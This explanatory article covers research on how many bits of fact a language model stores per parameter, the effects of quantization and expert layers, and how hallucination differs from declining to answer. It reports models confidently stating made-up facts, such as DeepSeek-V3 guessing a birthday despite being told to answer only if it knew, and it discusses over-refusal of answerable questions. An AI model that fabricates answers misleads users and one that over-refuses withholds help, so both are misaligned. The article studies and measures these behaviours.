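# How many facts a language model can store per parameter, and whether it must make up the rest

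## Storing a fact and admitting ignorance are two different abilities

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. It writes by picking one according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. It stores everything it has learned in its parameters, the adjustable numbers of a neural network. A "7B" model has seven billion of them. Each number has limited precision, and the count does not grow as the model learns, so the model can hold only a limited number of facts, far fewer than the world contains. Researchers have asked how many facts fit into a given number of parameters, and what a model does when asked about a fact it hasn't stored. It can say that it doesn't know, or it can state a plausible falsehood as fact, which researchers call a hallucination.

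Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actual next word more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to a research paper of the same name, points out that this text gives the model examples of fluent language but no labels marking statements as true or false. Pretraining produces a base model, which already contains most of the facts the finished model will have. Post-training then gives the model sample answers to learn from, or rewards some of its answers over others, which mostly changes how it uses those facts.

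### How many bits a fact takes

Researchers measure the size of a fact in bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, write a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996). If the value could be any of *n* equally likely options before it is known, the fact takes log2(*n*) bits. A yes-or-no fact takes one bit. A birthday among 365 equally likely days takes about 8.5 bits, so eight or nine well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify it. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits, because general knowledge narrows the candidates only to roughly 500 years.

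The information in a set of independent facts is the sum of the bits in each one. Allen-Zhu and Li generated invented people and randomly gave each one a pronoun (2 options), a full birth date (67,200), a birth city (200), a university (300), a field of study (100) and an employer (263). That comes to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. Each person also had a working city, but it added nothing to the count because it was always the city of the employer's headquarters. A model can work it out from the employer and a single list of headquarters shared by everybody.

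A model can also hold part of a fact. Suppose it has the right month for someone's birthday but gives each of that month's 30 days an equal chance. It lacks log2(30), or 4.9, of the 8.5 bits needed to specify the date, so it holds the other 3.6. Allen-Zhu and Li count stored bits this way, subtracting the uncertainty that the model's probabilities leave about the right value from the bits in the fact. They estimate that well-trained models store about 2 bits per parameter. Partial storage of this kind is of little use to the person asking, because a model that picks a date from the right month will still be wrong 29 times out of 30.

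### Why only some facts need storing one by one

The headquarters example illustrates a general difference between systematic facts, which follow from a rule, and arbitrary facts, which do not. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives 572 < 120523 as an example of a systematic fact. There are about 500 billion pairs of different whole numbers below a million, and one rule orders them all: the number with more digits is larger, and if both have equally many, the first differing digit from the left decides. A model that has learned this rule does not need to memorize individual cases. The paper's example of an arbitrary fact is a post reporting that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, which a model could not work out even from every other lunch report ever written. Storing the birthdays of a million strangers takes 8.5 million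 bits, plus whatever the names require, and better training cannot reduce that figure.

OpenAI makes the same point with photographs. A program trained on millions of pictures labelled "cat" or "dog" learns to tell the animals apart. If the labels are the pets' birthdays instead, any program will keep making errors on new pictures, because a pet's appearance doesn't reveal its birthday. Spelling and matching parentheses follow patterns that can be learned, as telling cats from dogs does, and large models rarely get them wrong.

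Real facts often fall somewhere between those a model can derive and those it must memorize. Li wanted test questions whose answers a model could not derive, and so left out questions about the research fields of machine-learning academics, which a model could infer from where they publish. The remaining questions were closer to asking when a student hacking contest was founded, which a model can't answer unless it has stored the year. Li argues more broadly that, unlike founding years, skills such as reasoning can be compressed, so better training can fit them into fewer parameters.

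The distinction also matters for diagnosing errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten tries it answered 2 or 3. Its sibling DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. A full memory did not cause the failure, and more storage would not have been the natural fix. Kalai and Vempala doubt that such mistakes should count as hallucinations. The rest of the subject is mostly about arbitrary facts, which a model can get right only by storing them or by luck.

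### Calibration, and the weather forecaster

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they announce a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. The example goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid. Calibration is a weaker property than knowing the weather. Kalai and Vempala point out that a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, even though this doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a particular day.

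A calibrated language model with no information about a stranger's birthday correctly gives each day a probability of 1/365. But the model writes by drawing from its probabilities, so when asked for the birthday, it states one particular date as confidently as a date it had stored. That date is wrong 364 times in 365, and the reader never sees the 1/365. Kalai and Vempala use this mechanism to prove that a calibrated base model must state falsehoods at a rate close to the share of facts that appeared only once in its training data.

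Pretraining pushes models toward calibration because it rewards better prediction. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that is 70% confident on some set of questions and right on 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on those questions would improve its predictions, so one would expect training to do that. To measure calibration, they drew 50 answers to each question, had another model group them by meaning, and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models they tried were well calibrated when they answered directly, without writing out reasoning first. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and size made little difference. Many of the post-trained versions were overconfident.

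A small memory does not seem to prevent a model from giving calibrated probabilities. That is only somewhat encouraging, because a forecaster who always predicts the yearly average is calibrated too. To decline the right questions, a model needs probabilities that differ between the facts it has stored and the facts it hasn't. It also needs to say "I don't know" when its probabilities are spread evenly across the possible answers, which it can do without storing the missing 8.5 bits.

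### Two models that know the same amount

How many facts a model stores and what it does when it doesn't know an answer are easy to confuse, because both affect how many answers it gets wrong. Suppose two models take the same 100-question test and are allowed to decline questions. Three measures help separate the two abilities. Accuracy is the share of all questions a model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share of all questions it answers wrongly. The wrong-answer share is calculated only from the questions the model didn't get right, as the share of those it answered wrongly instead of declining.

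| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Error rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 76 | 4 | 20% | 76% | 95% |
| Model B | 20 | 8 | 72 | 20% | 8% | 10% |

A and B tie on a scoreboard that reports only accuracy, because each gives 20 correct answers. But B's answers are more reliable, since 20 of its 28 are right, compared with 20 of A's 96.

Model B also declined only questions whose answers it didn't hold, which is harder than just declining often. A model that held the same 20 facts but declined 72 questions at random would give 28 answers, of which five or six would be right and about 22 wrong. B still got all 20 right, so it must have had some usable signal about which facts it held. A low share of wrong answers means little unless accuracy is also preserved, because a program that declines every question gives no wrong answers.

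The three measures fit together in one line:

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × wrong-answer share

For Model A that is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, and for Model B it is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. The first factor depends largely on what the model has stored, and the second largely on how it handles questions about facts it hasn't stored.

Two models can answer about the same share of questions correctly but differ widely in how often they admit ignorance. On a factual test called SimpleQA, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. Of the questions it didn't get right, o4-mini gave a wrong answer to 99%, compared with 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, so this comparison reveals little about the effect of parameter count. *KGHaluBench*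 (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, includes two models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Both described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often.

*Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, provides the clearest example. Jais-3-3.7B and the similarly sized Qwen3.5-4B both answered about 15% of the questions correctly on a test of specialist knowledge. On the questions they did not get right, Jais declined to answer 70% of the time and Qwen 27%. The Jais models decline this often only at high reasoning effort, when they write at length before answering. At low effort they rarely decline. The parameters are the same in both settings, so the number of parameters cannot explain the difference in how often the models decline.

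A model that can store many facts may still guess when it lacks one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model of about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in the autumn. OpenAI argues that admitting ignorance may even be easier for a small model, because a model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that has learned a little must judge whether it has learned enough to answer each question.

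### Reading the published figures

Researchers use "hallucination rate" for more than one of these quantities. OpenAI uses it to mean the error rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the specialist-knowledge test on which Jais and Qwen tied, defines it as the wrong-answer share and counts partly correct answers among the questions not answered correctly. The choice of definition can reverse a ranking. A strong model that gets 90 questions right, 10 wrong and declines none has an error rate of 10%, far better than Model A's, but its wrong-answer share is 100%, which is worse than Model A's.

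Many papers do not separate confident errors from admissions of ignorance. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had.

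Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how much a model stores. Lucky guesses raise it slightly on questions about birthdays but substantially on true-or-false questions, where a model guessing on 80 items it doesn't know would get 40 right on average. Over-refusal, or declining questions the model could have answered, lowers it. Li estimates that a cautious refusal policy can hide tens of percentage points of what a model knows. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the fact is missing. Kim and colleagues found that models correct some wrong answers when the same question is reworded without added hints. They suggest trying about ten rewordings before concluding that a model lacks the knowledge.

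Of the three numbers, accuracy on arbitrary facts is the most likely to be fixed by a model's size, because the model has to store those facts in its parameters. Size alone does not set the wrong-answer share, which varies in the Jais models even with one set of parameters. But size might still limit how well a small model can tell the questions it should decline from the ones it should answer. The error rate depends on both accuracy and the wrong-answer share.

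## Experiments that measure how many bits of fact a parameter holds

The figure of about 2 bits per parameter comes from models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained only on invented biographies. Inventing the people let them set how many separate facts the text contained and how often each one appeared. Ordinary web text would not have worked, because nobody knows either number for it.

### Working out stored bits from the loss

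Each invented person has attributes worth 47.6 bits and a three-part name, which a program picked from 160 million possible names. The program then wrote six sentences about the person, such as "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." It varied the order of the sentences and chose from 50 wordings for each attribute, so a person's birthday could appear a thousand times in training with hardly any paragraph repeated. Each appearance counts as one exposure. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters, starting from random values, on datasets of 10,000 to 10 million people. Most of the models used a slightly modernized version of the GPT-2 architecture, which OpenAI published in 2019.

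They calculated how much each model had stored from its loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. The loss is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that the model gives to the text, so it is zero when the model is certain of the right words. Only the loss on names and attribute values matters here, because a model can predict a stock phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance" without having learned a fact about anyone.

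For this dataset, they define the capacity ratio as

R = [N × log2(N₀ / e^p₁) + N × log2(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

N is the number of people and P the number of parameters. The second term covers the attributes. S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attribute values, about 212 trillion, and log2(S₀) gives the 47.6 bits. p₂ is the loss on one person's values, added up over the attributes and averaged over all the people. e^p₂ converts that loss into the effective number of combinations the model is still choosing between. If the model has learned every value, p₂ is 0 and e^p₂ is 1, so the formula counts all 47.6 bits per person. If it has learned nothing, e^p₂ equals S₀, and the formula counts log2(1), or zero, bits. If it has learned only some of the information, such as the month of a birthday, the formula counts part of the 47.6 bits.

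The first term covers the names. N₀ is the 160 million possible names, and p₁ is the average loss on a name at the start of a biography. Even a perfect model can't know whose biography comes next, so the best it can do is give each of the N people a probability of 1/N. This makes e^p₁ equal to N and gives log2(N₀/N) bits per name. That is about 14 bits when the dataset has 10,000 people and 4 bits when it has 10 million, because learning which names are in the dataset is less informative when it contains more of the possible names.

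A counting argument connects the loss to the parameters. If a model's parameters could take only 1,000 different settings, training could produce at most 1,000 different models, which together could reproduce at most 1,000 different datasets without error. A model that can learn any one of 2^B equally likely datasets perfectly therefore needs at least 2^B possible settings, or B bits. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for models that learn imperfectly, and dropping the small terms from their result gives the formula. The argument only works for random data, because a designer who knew the dataset in advance could write it into the program itself, and the parameters wouldn't need to store anything.

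### Two bits after a thousand exposures, one after a hundred

When the models were trained on each fact 1,000 times, the peak ratio was consistently between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. Whether a model had many narrow layers or a few wide ones made little difference. A model learned the dataset almost perfectly if it contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li also replaced the biographies with strings of random ID codes. They varied the number of codes per person from 1 to 50, the number of options for each part of a code from 10 to 10,000, and the length of each part from 1 to 50 tokens (words or word fragments). The peak ratio stayed at 2 or above. This is good evidence that capacity should be measured in bits, because if the limit were on the number of facts or words, the ratio would have changed with their size.

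A model with a low loss on a biography may still be unable to answer questions about the person. To check, the researchers trained each model further on questions and answers about half the people, then asked it about the other half. The models could use nearly all the stored facts to answer, with a 1.2-fold drop in accuracy for models right at their storage limit. This result depends on the varied wording of the biographies. A model trained on one fixed paragraph per person still stores almost 2 bits per parameter, but earlier experiments by the same researchers found that it can answer almost none of the questions.

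With only 100 exposures to each fact, the peak ratio fell to about 1 bit per parameter, and the choice of architecture began to matter. At 1,000 exposures, the LLaMA and Mistral architectures stored as much as GPT-2, and so did a GPT-2 without its feed-forward layers, which many researchers had assumed store the facts. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as LLaMA and Mistral, and removing its feed-forward layers cut its capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. The other designs apparently learn facts more slowly than the standard GPT-2 but can eventually store about as much.

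In a later part of the series, Allen-Zhu used the 100-exposure test to compare transformers, the usual architecture, with "linear" models. Linear models keep a fixed-size running summary of earlier text instead of looking back at every word. They could store about 40% more knowledge, but the transformers could reason two to four times as deeply.

A model with 1 billion parameters, twice the size of the largest in these experiments, would hold 2 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. The facts about one person take up 47.6 bits, plus about 2 for the name, so the model could store the facts about roughly 40 million people, or 20 million if each fact appeared only 100 times in training. These figures come from total capacity, and the same 2 billion bits could instead hold roughly half the information about 80 million people. For nearly perfect recall, a developer would have to stop at 1.8 bits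 per parameter, or about 36 million people.

### How precise each parameter has to be

A computer usually stores each parameter in 16 or 32 bits during training. To save memory, developers often round the parameters afterwards to one of 256 levels, which takes 8 bits each (int8), or to one of 16 levels, which takes 4 (int4). Allen-Zhu and Li tried both on their trained models. Rounding to int8 had a negligible effect, even on models that were already full, so facts take up about a quarter of the 8 bits. Rounding to int4 cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, which would leave the billion-parameter model with room for facts about roughly 14 million people.

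For anyone buying memory, it is fairer to compare models of the same file size. One gigabyte fits 1 billion int8 parameters or 2 billion int4 parameters. The int8 model holds 2 billion bits of fact and the int4 model only 1.4 billion, so doubling the number of parameters doesn't make up for the capacity lost by rounding to int4.

The rounding does less damage if the model trains with it from the start, as Allen-Zhu and Li suspected. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) tested this on the same kind of biographies. Among models of about 25 million parameters, those with 16-bit parameters stored 1.72 bits per parameter, and those trained in int4 stored 1.0 to 1.2, depending on how quickly the researchers reduced the size of the training steps. When the researchers converted finished 16-bit models to int4, the models stored only 0.12 to 0.17 bits per parameter. That is far below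 the 0.7 that Allen-Zhu and Li found, even though one of the four conversion methods was the one they had used. How much a finished model loses when compressed seems to depend heavily on the details.

| Contents of 1 GB | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Bits of fact | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit parameters | 0.5 billion | 2 | 1.0 billion | 20 million |
| int8, rounded after training | 1 billion | 2 | 2.0 billion | 40 million |
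| int4, rounded after training | 2 billion | 0.7 | 1.4 billion | 28 million |
| int4 throughout training | 2 billion | 1.0–1.2 | 2.0–2.5 billion | 40–50 million |

The first three rows use the ratios from Allen-Zhu and Li, and the last uses those from Paudel and Sheshappanavar. The last row might understate the advantage, because int8 models in the newer study stored only 1.6 to 1.7 bits per parameter. It could also overstate it, because it extrapolates a result from 25 million parameters to 2 billion. With the usual training schedule, int4 models kept 89% of the 16-bit capacity at the smallest size tested but only 58% at 25 million parameters, and that share might well keep falling in larger models.

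Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested models with precision as low as ternary, in which most parameters can only be −1, 0 or 1. The ternary models first stored a fair number of facts, then appeared to lose most of them late in training, ending at about 0.16 bits per parameter. The drop came from the month of birth, which none of the ternary models learned to predict. The parameters responsible for outputting the months grew without limit as training failed to reduce the error. A schedule that spent less time at the harmful step sizes raised the figure to 0.41 bits per parameter, so at least part of the apparent limit was a training failure. The researchers leave open how much knowledge the models had really lost, because the models' other predictions hadn't changed. Even with the better schedule, ternary models stored only about a quarter as much per parameter as 16-bit ones.

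### Junk text, expert layers and lookup tables

The experiments so far trained models only on text worth learning. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on a mix of one part useful biographies and seven parts junk. The junk was biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the models learned almost nothing about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, adding the junk cut the models' capacity for useful facts by as much as 20-fold, from about 1 bit per parameter to about 0.05.

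Longer training helped, but not enough to offset the junk. At 300 exposures the ratio was 3 times lower than the 1 bit per parameter that clean text gives at 100 exposures, and at 1,000 exposures it was still 1.3 times lower. The variety of the junk did more damage than its quantity. When the seven parts of junk came from only 1,000 people, repeated over and over, the capacity for useful facts didn't change.

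The researchers reduced this loss by putting the same special token in front of every useful passage, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" in front of every paragraph from Wikipedia. The model was not told what the token meant, but it learned to prioritize storing text that carried it. The loss at 100 exposures shrank from 20-fold to 2-fold, and at 300 exposures the model matched the 1 bit per parameter from clean text. The 20-fold loss may be close to a worst case, because the useful and useless biographies had the same form, whereas junk on the web often looks different from an encyclopedia.

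Many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and the model sends each token through only one or a few of them to save computation. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts per layer, which used only 8.8% of their parameters for any one token. Capacity dropped 1.3-fold at 1,000 exposures and 1.5-fold at 100, far less than the roughly 11-fold drop expected if only the parameters used for each token stored facts. A mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion parameters should then hold roughly 150 billion bits, even if it uses only 9 billion parameters at a time. Allen-Zhu later recovered some of the lost capacity by adding small layers that mix information between neighbouring tokens.

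Added memory layers take the same idea further. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes several designs that build large lookup tables into the model, which reads only a few entries for each token. According to the paper, these designs add much more capacity with negligible extra computation. The table entries are parameters too. Experts and lookup tables let a model use less computation per parameter, but that doesn't mean each parameter holds more bits.

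Facts can also be kept outside the parameters. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, put factual values in an external database and excluded them from the loss, so that the model learned to look them up rather than memorize them. Their models were competitive with much larger ones on standard tests. The limit on bits per parameter still applies, but it constrains fewer of the facts that the model can state.

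### Why random strings give a higher figure

The other widely quoted figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, comes from an experiment on random data that contained no facts or English. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on strings of 64 random tokens. Each token was equally likely to be any of 2,048 possible tokens, so it carried 11 bits and a whole string carried 704. Since no rule could help predict the next token, a model that did better than chance on a string from its training data must have memorized something about that string.

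The researchers measured memorization as compression. Writing down a string takes 704 bits without the model. A standard compression method that uses the model's predictions needs fewer bits, and the number can be calculated from the model's loss. They counted the bits saved as what the model had memorized, and added up the savings over all the strings. They repeated the experiment with more and more strings and took the highest total as the model's capacity. The total grew with the amount of data for small datasets, because the model could memorize everything, and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million 16-bit parameters reached about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete strings, or 3.65 bits per parameter.

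Averaged over models of different depths and widths, capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit ones. Doubling the precision increased capacity by only 9%, which fits the finding that rounding parameters from 16 bits to 8 barely reduces it. Individual models ranged from 2.9 to 4.2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues point out that their figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best parameter settings.

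They also describe the 2-bit figure as an estimate "via quantization", meaning rounding, but it came from the loss of models that had not been rounded. The two figures differ mainly because the experiments counted different things and required different things of the model. Every token of a random string counts, but only the names and values in a biography do, even though the model also has to learn English sentences, 50 wordings per attribute and the list of 300 universities. A model can also memorize a random string as a fixed sequence, whereas the same birthday appears in a different sentence each time, and the model must be able to produce it in all of them.

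The models trained on random strings also saw each item far more often. A million training steps with 2,048 strings each come to about 2 billion readings, so each string in a dataset of 100,000 gets about 20,000 exposures, compared with 1,000 for each biography. But longer training may not explain much of the gap. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 40,000 exposures, 40 times as many as for the biographies, to bare facts in the form (Paris, capital of, France) but with random content. The result stayed close to 2 bits per parameter, at 2.04 to 2.19 on all but the smallest datasets. The comparison isn't exact, because they required every fact to be right, which is stricter than counting partial knowledge.

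The number of bits a parameter holds varies with the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to examples with random labels and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the earlier figure of 3.6. Capacity still grew in proportion to the number of parameters, as it seems to in all these experiments. For questions about facts, 2 bits per parameter is the better guide because it was measured on facts that the models could use to answer questions.

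### Counting facts in a real table

Two months after the biography experiments appeared, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) measured capacity more simply, and on real data, in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*. They trained models of up to 0.5 billion parameters on facts from a table of company records with 10 million rows, so that a model prompted with a company's name would give a detail such as its founding date. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts of which it could reproduce at least 95% exactly. Capacity grew linearly with model size, and a line fitted to small models predicted the result for one eight times as large. Capacity also rose with the number of times a model saw each fact in training, levelling off at about 1,000 exposures. With fewer than about 35 exposures, the models could hardly reach 95% on any dataset.

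Lu and colleagues then extended their count to Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. They estimated that a model trained on each fact 100 times would need a trillion parameters to memorize them all, or about 67 parameters per fact. They counted whole facts, so this figure doesn't convert directly into bits per parameter.

In these experiments, models also wasted space. Learning who runs each company and which company each person runs took as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts, although the second set could in principle be worked out from the first. Facts that a model could have calculated, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes, also took as much capacity as unrelated facts. Only closely matched attributes of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type, shared space. A fact that could be derived from others may still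 use up parameters if training doesn't lead the model to derive it.

Basareh and colleagues think poor tuning causes some of this waste. When they adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies had done, memorizing data with exploitable patterns took models just as large as memorizing random data. The patterns included relations that hold both ways, such as being someone's sibling, and relations that follow from two others, such as being someone's grandmother. After a much wider search over training settings, smaller models could memorize the patterned data. So the waste that Lu and colleagues saw came at least partly from training rather than architecture. However, Basareh and colleagues used different data, and nobody tunes a large commercial model separately for each collection of facts.

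Basareh and colleagues also make the bolder claim that capacity grows exponentially with a model's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token), and that language models may therefore hold much more than earlier estimates suggest. Their own figures give reason for caution. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, each pointing to one of 16,640 entities, which makes about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that memorized it had only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, the list that gives every entity its own row of numbers. If those parameters alone stored the facts, each would have to hold about 150 bits, but each is only a 32-bit number. Most of the facts must therefore be stored in the embedding table, which held 99% of all the parameters and grew with the dataset because every new entity added a row. When the researchers count the whole model, they find that capacity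 levels off at slightly more than 2 bits per parameter. Their result changes our understanding of where a small model can store facts without overturning the estimate of how many it can store.

### From invented people to a model trained on the web

At 2 bits per parameter, Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. They estimate that Wikipedia has 4.5 billion words and the textbooks 16 billion. For the textbook estimate, they looked up how many titles three big publishers sell, rounded the total up to 100,000 and assumed 160,000 words per book. They did not measure how many bits of knowledge these 20.5 billion words contain, and their claim holds only if the average is below 0.68 bits per word.

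The paper's example biography uses 54 words for its 47.6 bits, or 0.88 bits per word, and its sentences are rather padded. At that density, the combined text would contain 18 billion bits and need 9 billion parameters. Textbooks often repeat one another, which would lower both figures, so the claim could still be right. The case for Wikipedia alone is much stronger, since it would fit into 7 billion parameters even at 3 bits per word. The estimate for Wikidata doesn't contradict this, because its 15 billion facts would exceed 14 billion bits, the capacity of 7 billion parameters, even if each were a yes-or-no fact.

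These figures assume ideal conditions, with 1,000 exposures to each fact and no other text taking up space. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that on the real web, a single pass through a large crawl may expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times but to an obscure person's birthday only once. At 100 exposures per fact, the 7 billion parameters would hold 7 billion bits. If the 20-fold loss from unlabelled junk also applied, they would hold 0.35 billion bits, far too few for Wikipedia.

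The effect of mixing in other text may also be less smooth than these multipliers suggest. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) added invented biographies to real web text and found abrupt changes in how much the models learned from them. Near such a change, an average number of bits per parameter would be a poor guide to how much a model learns.

Real text also presents the same fact in many forms. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) trained models with 35 million parameters on biographies of invented people and question-and-answer pairs about them. The two formats competed for capacity even though they contained the same facts, and the question-and-answer pairs were favoured. In the experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, rewording facts within a single format had used almost no extra capacity. A model trained on web text that gives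 the same birthday in a biography, a table and a quiz may use capacity to store it more than once.

A model must also use its parameters for grammar, reasoning, code and everything else it learns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real web text instead of random strings, the models again began by memorizing individual passages. Once there was more text than the models could memorize, they stored less about particular passages and learned more of the general patterns that help with all of them. Models in use today are trained on far more text than they could memorize. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize only one bit for about every 520 tokens.

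Some evidence suggests that results from small models carry over to larger ones. Morris and colleagues used capacity to predict how reliably an observer could tell whether a passage had been in a model's training data. This gets harder as the amount of data grows relative to the model's size. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on web text, they chose dataset sizes predicted to give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and measured 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. This supports the idea that capacity keeps growing in proportion to size, although it is a less direct test of the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu has since trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text, and the differences between architectures that he had found in tiny models on invented data largely held up. Those comparisons use benchmark scores, which can rank designs but don't measure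 how many bits a model has stored.

Researchers can't apply the capacity formula to a web-trained model because nobody can count the facts in web text. Li instead takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the theoretical range and tests released models by asking them questions. The experiments with invented data give an approximate upper limit for those models. How close a model comes to that limit depends mostly on how often its training text repeats each fact.

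## What released models of different sizes can recall

Li tested factual recall in 201 released models with 1,400 questions. To measure the effect of size, he used 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They come from 19 developers and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

The questions fall into seven tiers of 200 each. Examples include the capital of Norway in the first tier, the year of the Battle of Hastings in the third, the founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine, in the fifth, and the mouth of a minor river in northern Russia in the seventh.

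Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six "landmark" models. Five are open-weight models, from Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Kimi K2.5 with 1 trillion, and the sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is not public. A question belongs in the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh tier holds questions that all six landmarks missed. Li dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which often means the question is ambiguous.

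Li used GPT-5 to write most of the easy questions. It was little help with the hard ones, because a model can't write reliable questions about facts it can't recall. About 82% of its questions were in the two easiest tiers, even when Li asked for harder ones. He took the hard questions from Wikidata and from indexes of computer-science publications. Questions about computer scientists require the person's field and also one paper, system, institution or co-author, since a model could easily guess the field alone.

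A correct answer scores one point, and the right field without a supporting detail scores half a point. A model's accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores. It measures how much the model can recall but not how often it guesses, because wrong answers and refusals both score zero.

### Sixteen points for every tenfold increase in size

Li fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = 24.2% + 15.9% × log10(parameters in billions)

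The line predicts an accuracy of 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 40% for 10 billion, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for 1 trillion. Doubling a model's size adds about 5 percentage points. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among the 93 models (R-squared = 0.910). That figure is somewhat inflated because Li left out models that refused to answer very often or that post-training had damaged. In a separate analysis of 100 open-weight models, size accounted for 81%.

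Li's scores for five models show where the extra points come from:

| Model | Parameters | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 87% | 60% | 13% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 97% | 96% | 51% | 26% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 98% | 99% | 84% | 71% | 30% | 10% | 6% | 57% |
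| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 billion | 99% | 99% | 90% | 80% | 51% | 21% | 9% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 100% | 99% | 97% | 96% | 84% | 46% | 18% | 77% |

The 8-billion-parameter model recalls almost all the facts in the first two tiers and almost none from the fifth onward. Larger models do much better on obscure facts but only slightly better on common ones, which smaller models already recall.

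In the experiments on invented facts, a model with ten times the parameters could hold ten times as many facts. On Li's test, the same increase adds only 16 points. The two results are compatible because the world has far more obscure facts than famous ones, so each harder tier of the test represents a much larger body of facts but still has only 200 questions.

The figure of 16 points also depends heavily on how Li built the test. If each landmark answered every question up to its own tier and none beyond it, accuracy would rise by one seventh, or 14.3 points, from each landmark to the next. The five open-weight landmarks span a 2,000-fold range of sizes in four steps, so that would be about 17 points per tenfold increase in size. A test with differently spaced landmarks would have given a different slope. But the design did not guarantee that dozens of models from many developers, none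 of them used in the sorting, would fall close to the same line.

Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy and the parameters active for each token explained 41%. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. The line predicts 69% accuracy from the total and 49% from the active parameters, and the model scored 69%. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that idle experts still store facts.

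### Newer models reason better but recall little more

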